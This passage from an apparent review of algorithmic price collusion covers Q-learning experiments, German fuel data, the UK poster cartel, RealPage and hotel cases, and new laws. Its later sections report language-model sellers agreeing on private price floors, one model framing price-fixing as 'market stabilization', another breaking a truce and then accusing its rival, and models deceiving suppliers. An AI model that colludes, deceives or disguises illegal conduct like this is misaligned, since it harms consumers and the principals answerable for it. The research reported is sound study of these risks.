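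Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the claim of genuine collusion more strictly in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced the price war. A one-period price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later. They then froze both sellers' Q-tables and calculated each seller's most profitable plan against its rival, allowing deviations to continue beyond one period. This plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and only one pair had both sellers already earning as much as they could.

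This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which reported that sellers lost an average of 0.2 percent by not playing their best response and that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only a single price change from the settled prices, after which the seller went back to its old table. That table is a poor guide in situations the seller rarely visited in training, so a discount that fails when the seller returns to the table may succeed as the first step of a better plan. Less training explains only part of the difference, since the best plan still gained 10.4 percent in five pairs trained until their behaviour stabilized, as in the original experiment.

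Epivent and Lambin had found that sellers start the same price war whether a rival raises or cuts its price, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw this response to price increases in 960 of their 1,024 pairs. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) objects that a seller should normally go along with a rival's increase rather than punish it. In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every one of the 225 possible situations, so high prices would return after any disturbance.

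Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that if the system were simply returning to its resting point, a small discount would not make prices fall further before they recovered. The two positions are close, because prices usually stay low for a time before they recover. Those low prices make a single discount unprofitable, even if the seller imposing them can't tell a discount from an increase. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, likewise found that Q-learning sellers respond to a discount with one 1.3 times as large, and that the first discount loses money.

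The high price is therefore a norm that punishment enforces against a single discount but mostly not against a well-planned series of deviations, and it survives because neither seller tries such a series. How much this matters in practice depends on how easily a firm could find the better plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated it with full knowledge of the rival's table and with the rival's learning switched off, advantages a real competitor would probably lack. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), a paper on countermeasures, still follows the original reading and treats the learned tables as an implicit code of punishments.

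### Training time and unfamiliar rivals

Calvano and colleagues found that, with mid-range settings, their algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about eight years if sellers set prices every five minutes, or almost a century if they set them hourly. Profits started to rise well before then, though only modestly at first. Firms could also train their algorithms in simulation before using them in the market, but the simulated rival might behave quite differently from the real one.

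To test how much of the training carries over, Calvano and colleagues split up their trained pairs and matched each algorithm with one it had not trained with. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The algorithms kept learning, and the index regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-paired algorithms in the same way but turned learning off. On a similar scale for prices, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13 and stayed there.

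The researchers also matched each trained seller with a scripted rival that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the trained sellers had undercut it. A seller that had learned to avoid price wars in general should not have undercut this rival, so the algorithms had learned only how to deal with one particular partner.

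Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning is not yet much of a threat to competition. They argue that it learns collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the experiments commit both firms to the same algorithm with the same settings, started at the same moment. They take this much coordination to suggest that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement anyway. Firms would also have little reason to keep using Q-learning, since the first alternative pricing rule the researchers considered did better. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that nobody has shown Q-learning to be widespread in commercial pricing.

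Newer algorithms weaken the argument about time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network sets the price and another estimates how profitable each price will be. Q-learning treats 1.60 and 1.61 as unrelated options, but soft actor-critic can set any price in a range and applies what it learns about one price to nearby prices. It also explores more where its estimates are less certain. In the two-seller market from the 2020 experiment, some runs reached a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices are set hourly.

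Most runs fell short of that. After 50,000 periods, learned responses made 36 percent of the tested one-period discounts unprofitable. When a discount was unprofitable, the rival typically punished it for one period, and then the two sellers raised their prices step by step, matching each other, until they were back at the old level. Some sellers in the other runs also punished, but too weakly to deter the discount. The profit index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, while sellers who priced at random would have reached about 0.40.

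The 36 percent is hard to interpret by itself, because the share of unprofitable discounts was 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. A seller whose rival already charges a low price has little to gain from a discount, with or without punishment. The price war that follows a discount in the successful runs is better evidence of enforcement. When a discount was profitable, it typically raised profit by a few hundredths of a percent, so even then the seller had little reason to leave the high price.

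Frick briefly mentions another method, proximal policy optimization, that pushed the profit index above 0.80 in around 5,000 periods. Those sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have profited by undercutting them without being punished.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can stay high even when the sellers' algorithms make no threats and neither seller could do better by switching to another algorithm. Allowing only algorithms that make no threats, such as those that ignore a rival's prices, would therefore not be enough to prevent collusion. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the researchers' surprise at the result.

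One of the two sellers in the proof uses a *no-swap-regret* algorithm. In the long run, a seller using such an algorithm could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. These algorithms look safe because prices become competitive if both sellers use them, as the computer scientist Jason Hartline and two graduate students showed in 2024.

But suppose only seller A learns. Customers will pay up to 10, the product costs nothing to make, and the cheaper seller gets the whole market. Seller B ignores A and tosses a coin each round, charging 10 on heads and 4.90 on tails. If A charges 9.99, it sells in half the rounds and earns an average of just under 5. To sell in every round, it would have to charge 4.89, which earns slightly less, so A learns to charge 9.99. B sells only when it charges 4.90 and earns an average of 2.45. Customers pay about 7.44 on average, whereas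 competition would have brought the price close to zero.

B can do better by spreading its lower prices over a range. With the best mixture, each seller earns about 3.7 a round and customers pay about 7.4. This agrees with numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that the price is at least 2/e, or about 74 percent, of the monopoly price. A has no reason to change its algorithm, because B's prices would stay the same whatever A did. B has no reason to change either. If it charged 9.98 every round, it would win the market at first, but A would learn to charge 9.97, and the high prices would not last.

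Hartline does not consider this collusion because, he told Quanta Magazine, collusion requires two parties. To solve the problem, he would ban every pricing algorithm that lacks the no-swap-regret property. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without explicit threats.

The example also shows that an unprofitable deviation proves punishment only if the rival's response caused the loss. If an experimenter forced A to charge a different price for one round, A would lose money on average, as the discounting Q-learners did. But B would not respond, and A would lose money because 9.99 was already its best price.

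## Pricing software in real markets and before the law

Researchers who study real markets can't run a deviation test, because they have only the prices firms charged. They often don't know which firms use pricing software, let alone how it works.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The vendors advertised machine learning and said that most users let the software set prices without human intervention.

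Nobody had published a list of users, so the researchers inferred adoption from changes in stations' behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. For each station, the researchers measured how often it changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They then found the week in which each of these four measures changed most sharply, and counted the station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within a month of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

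Stations that buy software may also differ from others in ways such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a brand's headquarters might subsidize the software regardless of conditions at any one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

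The software probably raised margins by changing how the stations competed. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins when they adopted it. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with areas where none did. Better predictions of demand could also raise margins, but they should have helped a lone adopter too.

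An earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used slightly different measures of adoption and reported more about timing. Where a local market had two stations and both adopted the software, pump prices rose by an average of 4 euro cents a litre. Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both had adopted, which the researchers interpreted as the algorithms learning to collude. The commercial software may have learned faster than the simulated Q-learning sellers because it started from historical data, or something other than learning may explain the delay.

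The 2021 version also found that a station in such a pair became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but its response to price increases did not change. A faster response can remove the short-term profit from cutting a price. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents, so each earns €120 a day. One cuts its price by 2 cents and draws 400 litres a day from the other. If the rival takes a day to match the cut, the first station earns €140 that day and €100 a day afterwards, for as long as both prices stay low. If the rival matches within minutes, the first station earns about €100 a day from the start.

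Fast matching can therefore enforce a high price, but a competitor with no interest in collusion would also match price cuts quickly to keep its customers. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, sellers responded to a discount by pricing below it rather than just matching it. Clark and Ershov liken the German response to either a punishment strategy or price-matching, and without a deviation test, we can't tell from the data which it was. The researchers also did not know whether neighbouring stations bought the same software, and they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or vendor.

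*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) draws on a record of which Swedish stations used which algorithms and when, which the German study lacked. In 2021–2023 only a handful of stations used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This doesn't contradict the German result, in which software raised margins only where all the local rivals had it. Most Swedish algorithms followed fixed rules, and in areas with two stations they seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did, so a fast response doesn't prove that software has learned anything.

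Researchers disagree about how much this evidence shows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithms raise prices "substantial", citing the German study, patterns consistent with tacit collusion among Amazon sellers, and a finding that prices rise for everyone when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) describes direct evidence on collusion as still scarce. Both can be right, because most of this work measures prices without measuring what keeps them high.

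### The poster sellers and their ignore list

Trod and GB eye, two British companies, sold sport and entertainment posters on Amazon's UK site. GB eye was also Trod's wholesale supplier, and in 2010 Trod began to complain that GB eye was undercutting it. In March 2011 they agreed not to undercut each other unless another seller was cheaper than both. In *Case 50223* (2016), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK competition law, reconstructed the arrangement from emails, which can contain evidence that price data lacks.

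Each company used its own repricing software to carry out the deal. GB eye's program matched Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest seller. Trod's program updated prices every 15 minutes and automatically undercut competitors, but it did not undercut sellers on an "ignore list". On the first day, GB eye lowered about five prices to Trod's level to check whether Trod was keeping to the deal. Trod's software undercut them again, and Trod then discovered that it had failed to save GB eye on the list.

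Trod could also use the list to punish GB eye. In April 2011, annoyed that GB eye had not raised some prices, Trod threatened to take it off the list and sell all of its posters at a loss. In September 2012 Trod carried out a similar threat. It found that GB eye was cheaper on nearly all posters and wrote that it "had to remove you from ignore list" until GB eye repaired its software. Later that day Trod reported that prices were collapsing. A GB eye employee answered that the company had no reason to upset the balance, because it knew Trod would respond by undercutting it and taking its sales. A few days later GB eye set its software to match the lowest price on the site, whichever seller offered it. GB eye expected to lose sales to other sellers, but it would no longer undercut Trod by accident.

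This is peer sanctioning much as the theory describes it. The violations were probably mistakes, because a month earlier an Amazon update had stopped GB eye's program from recognizing Trod. The same GB eye employee told investigators that gaps in the correspondence could mean everything was working as planned, so the arrangement left less evidence when it was working well.

But people, not algorithms, decided that GB eye had broken the deal and how to respond. GB eye also had a reason to comply besides the threat of a price war, since Trod was an important wholesale customer that it did not want to lose.

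The arrangement lasted until at least July 2015, when GB eye reported it to the authorities. The CMA fined Trod £163,371 and gave GB eye immunity for reporting it. Such leniency gives a cartel member a reason to defect, and the threat of price cuts by its partner may not be enough to deter it.

### Why sellers need an agreement to break the law

UK law forbids agreements that restrict competition. It also forbids *concerted practices*, in which firms have no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. As the CMA explained in the poster decision, each firm must decide independently how to behave in the market. Direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct can break that rule. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains the same prohibitions, and a violation of Section 1 of the US Sherman Act likewise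 requires a contract, combination or conspiracy.

If Trod and GB eye had never been in touch, and each had simply told its software to match the cheapest seller, their prices might have been just as high, but there would have been no agreement to punish. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions a firm does not break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if the software then colludes without communicating.

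They give two reasons why authorities have concentrated on communication. First, it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price, because costs or demand might explain it instead. Second, when people coordinate, nobody can observe the pricing rules they follow, whereas a court can read an email as evidence.

### Landlords and hotels that share a program

Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier, in what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The supplier can keep prices high by giving all the competitors similar advice, without any of them punishing another. If there is any enforcement, it can be centralized.

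The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to help them raise rents together. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, as Rico (2025) reported, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026. RealPage may no longer use nonpublic data from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor and agreed to cooperate in the government's case against property managers, the US Department of Justice said. It did not admit wrongdoing.

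Renters had brought their own claims against RealPage's customers. In October 2026, a judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million in a case against dozens of corporate landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). These settlements don't establish how a court would have ruled.

According to 何 (2026), in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, the Third Circuit appeals court ruled on 29 July 2026 that a conspiracy claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City was plausible. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the hotels broke the law. Guests say the hotels gave nonpublic prices and occupancy rates to a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90 percent of the time. Room prices rose even as occupancy fell. The court accepted that using an algorithm is not anticompetitive in itself, but it borrowed a comparison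 from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former federal regulator: if a person may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm may not be allowed to either.

In these cases, the shared program and pooled data serve as evidence of an agreement when there is no direct communication between the sellers. There is no such evidence for petrol stations that run separate programs on public prices, or for the simulated sellers.

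### Statutes and guidance in late 2026

Some American states and cities restrict shared pricing software. California's statute, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It forbids firms to use a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege at the outset facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law applies only to housing and forbids landlords to set rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several owners' data. Opponents were challenging it in court in early 2026. Seattle and San Francisco have banned such tools in housing.

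None of these laws does much about sellers whose separate algorithms learn to respond to each other. California still requires a conspiracy or coercion, and New York requires a program that draws on several owners' data.

The EU and the UK have relied on existing law and guidance. Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the European Commission addressed algorithmic pricing in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors and has made it an enforcement priority. In a blog post, the CMA warned about cartels that use software to carry out their agreements, competitors that share a data hub, and "predictable agents", algorithms that respond so reliably to market events that rivals can tacitly coordinate with them. In a separate paper on AI agents, the CMA says that agents working for competing businesses may reduce competitive pressure as they interact, which it calls agentic collusion.

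Guidance can show firms what worries a regulator, but it can't make tacit coordination count as an agreement. It does rule out the excuse that an algorithm made the decision. In *Agentic AI*, Prompers, Ford and Plötz advise companies that this alone won't let them escape liability, and they expect regulators to ask whether a company could have foreseen or prevented the outcome.

### Whether the agreement requirement should go

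One argument for changing the law is that customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers talked. In 2019 a panel of experts advising the UK government said that a new legal approach might be needed if further evidence showed algorithms coordinating on their own. Clark and Ershov describe a proposal by several economists, including Calvano, to prohibit particular pricing rules instead of looking for communication. Unlike a human manager's hidden rule, an algorithm's rule is in its code, so authorities could test it in simulated markets before a firm uses it. A program that started a price war whenever a rival offered a discount would fail the test. Germany's Monopoly Commission, an independent advisory body, has suggested that if evidence of collusion emerges, firms accused of prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute to it.

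Opponents worry about penalizing firms that have done nothing unusual. Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, argues in Mondaq's *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination (Podcast)* that a business that chooses a popular pricing tool simply because it works well should not get into antitrust trouble for it. Oruc is talking about shared software, but the argument is stronger for separate programs, whose owners have not even chosen the same supplier. The software may also have benefits: in the 2021 version of the German study, the highest prices fell at adopting stations that had no local competitor.

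Price-following is the hardest case for the reformers. When a petrol station matches its neighbour's discount, drivers pay less that day. But if the neighbour expects its discount to be matched, it has no reason to offer one. A rule against answering price cuts would forbid much of normal competition. A narrower rule against punishment would require the authorities to recognize punishment in an algorithm. Economists still disagree about whether the simulated sellers were punishing anyone, even with complete access to the sellers' learned tables.

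*Dynamic pricing algorithms consumer harm and regulatory response* (2022) avoids the problem by not relying on antitrust law. It argues that algorithms can harm consumers without any collusion, so governments should regulate when and how firms set prices. One such rule would limit how often stations may change their prices. In the petrol example, if a station's rival had to wait a day before matching its discount, the station would earn an extra €20 on the first day, whatever either algorithm had learned. But drivers who use the rival station would also wait a day for the lower price.

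## Cartels formed by language-model sellers

Q-learning sellers typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices, one reason den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel doubted that such sellers threaten competition. A language model needs no such training, because a firm can describe the job to it in a few sentences and it already has whatever it learned about markets from the text it was trained on. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of language models into the market Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners, and the pairs were charging high prices within 300 periods.

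### Two sellers and two prompts

Both sellers ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In each period, a seller received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous period, because the model otherwise has no memory between periods. The researchers did not tell it that its rival was a computer, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

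Every prompt told the model to maximize long-run profit, but the prompts came in two versions. P1 added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and averaged the prices over the last 50 periods. Prices were above the competitive level of 1.47 under both versions. They were higher under P1, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and the two sellers' total profit came close to what a monopoly would earn. When asked, models given P1 also answered that a lower price sells more, so the extra sentence in P2 probably drew attention to this fact rather than adding new information. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

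The researchers then looked for signs that concern about price wars kept prices up. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from P1 sellers. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they ran 3,024 trials in which they returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the seller's plan with a warning against price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs. Implanting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038, so erasing the insights cannot explain both effects.

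One sentence of warning raised prices by 0.039 in one period, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The total effect of concerns about price wars could be larger if the sellers were already cautious. The warning raised P1 sellers' prices by only 0.020, against 0.058 for P2 sellers. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that P1 sellers were avoiding price wars without writing about them. However, sellers that already charge more may also have less reason to raise their prices.

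Fish and colleagues also measured how sellers responded to each other after period 100, because a seller can worry about a price war that its rival would never start. When a rival's price fell by 1, P1 sellers lowered theirs by an average of 0.10 in the next period, and about half of that change carried over to the period after. P2 sellers lowered theirs by only 0.02. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

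A punishment of this average strength would not deter a well-chosen discount. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66 for a single period, the demand formula gives that seller a gain of about 0.072. A rival with the average P1 response then lowers its price by about 0.027, and this reduction roughly halves in each following period. The first seller loses roughly 0.026 in total, so the discount is still profitable. But the average comes from whatever price changes happened to occur, and sellers might respond much more strongly to a large cut. They might also not be punishing at all, because two sellers that each drift toward the other's last price would produce the same statistical pattern.

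### Price floors agreed in private

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each would cover. By the third round, they had agreed on explicit price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

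The law would treat agents that message each other privately very differently from agents that only watch public listings. Private messages are the kind of evidence that exposed the poster sellers, while agents that don't send them are in the same legal position as petrol stations with separate pricing programs.

Punishment isn't needed to explain either version. Anthropic doesn't describe any agent breaking a price floor, and presents the result as an example of how agents built on the same model tend to act alike. In another of its experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their rewards. Agents that see the same listing may choose the same price because they reason in the same way. Matching prices aren't evidence of high prices either, since competing sellers also match each other's price cuts.

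### Agreements broken at the vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, competing models each run a vending machine at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five runs with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

In other business simulations, Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but this explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high.

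In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation". Later it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and wrote that this could pass as "market stabilization". It wrote that the worst case was the rival ignoring the proposal, and did not mention that the rival might accept and then cheat.

In July 2026, the company ran the Arena six times with Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which cites the company's post.

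In one case reported by Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the $2.14 price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulation's management to fine or disqualify Opus 5, although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the agreement first. The management accepted complaints throughout the test but never acted on them.

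Opus 5's response was probably too weak to make the breach unprofitable. Suppose each seller had been selling ten bottles a day and total sales did not change. On the first day, GPT-5.6 Sol sells 20 bottles at a margin of 64 cents and earns $12.80 instead of $6.50. After Opus 5 matches the price, GPT-5.6 Sol earns $6.40 a day, only 10 cents less than under the agreement, so it would take 63 days to lose the first day's gain. If Opus 5 had dropped to $1.80 and forced its rival to follow, two days would have been enough to erase that gain. But Opus 5 would have lost just as much on those two days, so it faced the usual problem of who pays for punishment.

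Opus 5 did threaten stronger sanctions. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale to its rivals, offered discounts only to those that kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened the others with a price war. The report does not describe Opus 5 carrying out such a threat. The models broke fourteen truces in six runs, which suggests that fear of retaliation did little to deter them, but we can't calculate how often they cheated without knowing how many truces held. We also don't know whether cheating was profitable. Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 on the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* doesn't show this, because it comes from the single-player test, in which Opus 5 had no rivals.

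The tendency to form cartels has risen and fallen from one model to the next. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8, which came before Fable 5 and Opus 5, still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion among the three models in four Arena games, although all three deceived their suppliers.

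### Markets with different models

Real competitors may well buy their models from different providers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four sellers used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, and could not communicate. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the table shows averages for the last 50 periods.

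| Sellers | Price | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

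GPT sellers' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so their negative index isn't evidence that they competed. With two GPT sellers present, prices settled in only 6 of 60 runs.

Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a similar result for firms that choose quantities instead of prices, with pairs of models from different providers colluding about as much as pairs of the same model. In the pricing experiment, the outcome depended on which models were present. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them, so prices in markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher level. The evidence for this is the overall pattern, because no individual mixed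 market differed significantly from its single-model counterparts on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept their prices higher but earned less. They charged 1.85 on average, compared with 1.79 for DeepSeek, and their profit index was 0.59, compared with 0.87. Gemini sellers could have closed the gap but rarely tried. Across all markets after period 30, they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time.

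Other differences between sellers do bring prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Two sellers told to maximize profit over a long horizon charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. This fell to 10 percent when one of them was told to care only about the short run, and to 7 percent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. It was 36 percent with three patient sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. A difference in model size hardly mattered. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion still charged 21 percent more than the competitive price, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

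Keppo and colleagues had used the theory of punishment to predict the effects of patience and data. In the earlier example of two sellers, undercutting gained 8 at once and lost 6 in every later period. A seller that values each period's profit at half the previous period's counts those later losses as only 6 in total, so it undercuts despite the threat. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices can't reliably tell when to punish.

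The way a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. Models that chose one price per period after seeing the full price history kept prices high. Models that saw only a summary of their own results, and chose a set of prices and probabilities for the next 25 periods, moved toward the competitive price.

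When a model that saw the full history competed with one that could not see its rival's prices, the first set a high price and the second learned to charge slightly less. The first occasionally cut its price briefly to win some customers, then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". Someone reading a price log could easily mistake the brief cuts for punishment followed by forgiveness, although the seller makes them for the immediate sales.

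### What high prices can show about enforcement

In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price settled at 3.00, which every seller had charged in the first period. The sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. By the demand formula, each earned about 0.03 a period, and any one of them could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.79. Even if the others had then charged the competitive price forever, it would have earned 0.08 a period, more than it earned at 3.00. The threat of a return to competition therefore could not have kept the price there. The sellers had mistaken a habit for an enforced norm, and customers were worse off than they would have been with a cartel.

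The same threat could work at the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts three rivals at 2.05 by charging 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, but would earn only 0.08 a period if its rivals responded by competing. A high price is therefore compatible with enforcement in one case but not the other, although both markets look equally stable.

We also can't rank models by their tendency to collude from how often their sellers mention price wars. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53 percent of their notes and Claude sellers in 4 percent, yet Claude sellers colluded far more when all the sellers in a market ran the same model. This doesn't contradict the finding of Fish and colleagues that a warning about price wars raises a given model's prices.

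The experiments on patience and data come closer to a test of enforcement because they change how well punishment should work. But poor data would also disrupt simple imitation, since a seller can't imitate a price it doesn't see. Calvano and colleagues could make a Q-learner less patient by changing one number, its discount factor, whereas telling a language model to care about the short run may lead it to draw on different business advice, whether or not it considers retaliation. Keppo and colleagues say they did not identify how the agents collude, and argue that the high price harms customers whatever its cause. They are right about the harm, but a regulator that wants to end it needs to know whether there is a threat of retaliation to remove.

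When sellers in these markets chose to undercut their rivals, the rivals often responded weakly or not at all. But sellers may undercut mainly when they expect little retaliation. If so, the data leave out the discounts that would have provoked a price war, and rivals look more tolerant than they are. An experimenter can avoid this problem by forcing a seller to discount.

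## Testing whether a high price is enforced

Calvano and colleagues could force a discount on one Q-learner and directly observe the other's response, because a trained Q-learner always sets the same price in the same situation. A language model samples its answers and may set a different price when it receives the same prompt twice, so if its price falls after a rival's forced discount, it might have fallen without the discount.

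Tran and Yu dealt with this by pausing a running market and cloning it, including every agent's price history and notes. In the clone, they force one seller to charge a lower price for one period. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, including the sampling seeds that determine which of its possible answers a model gives. The two versions should therefore stay identical until the rival sees the lower price, and any later difference comes from that price.

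As a check, they also cloned markets without forcing anything. Models they ran on their own server gave the same answers in both versions in 94 to 98 percent of calls. OpenAI's models follow the seeds only loosely and gave the same answers in 23 to 45 percent of calls, so their results are noisier but not biased.

### Two sellers at 1.81

The pricing game is the one Calvano and colleagues used, with a cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the experimenters make one of them cut its price by 10 percent, to 1.63, in a clone of the market. In the original market, the rival keeps charging 1.81. If the clone's rival charges 1.63 in the next period, it has matched the full cut of 0.18, so its response is 1 per unit of the cut. If it still charges 1.81, its response is 0.

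A response above 0 is not necessarily punishment. A seller that maximizes only this period's profit, and expects its rival to keep the lower price, will also lower its own price to win back customers. At these prices, it would match about 43 percent of its rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore compare each response with what such a seller would do.

The table shows what the seller earns by cutting its price if it returns to 1.81 in the next period and the rival responds for that period only. Profits are measured in units of a seller's profit in one competitive period, about 0.22, and next period's profit is multiplied by 0.95 to give its value today.

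| Rival's price in the next period | Response per unit | Gain from the cut | Loss in the next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (ignores the cut) | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | +0.18 |
| About 1.73 (maximizes current profit) | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 1.63 (matches the cut) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 | −0.24 |

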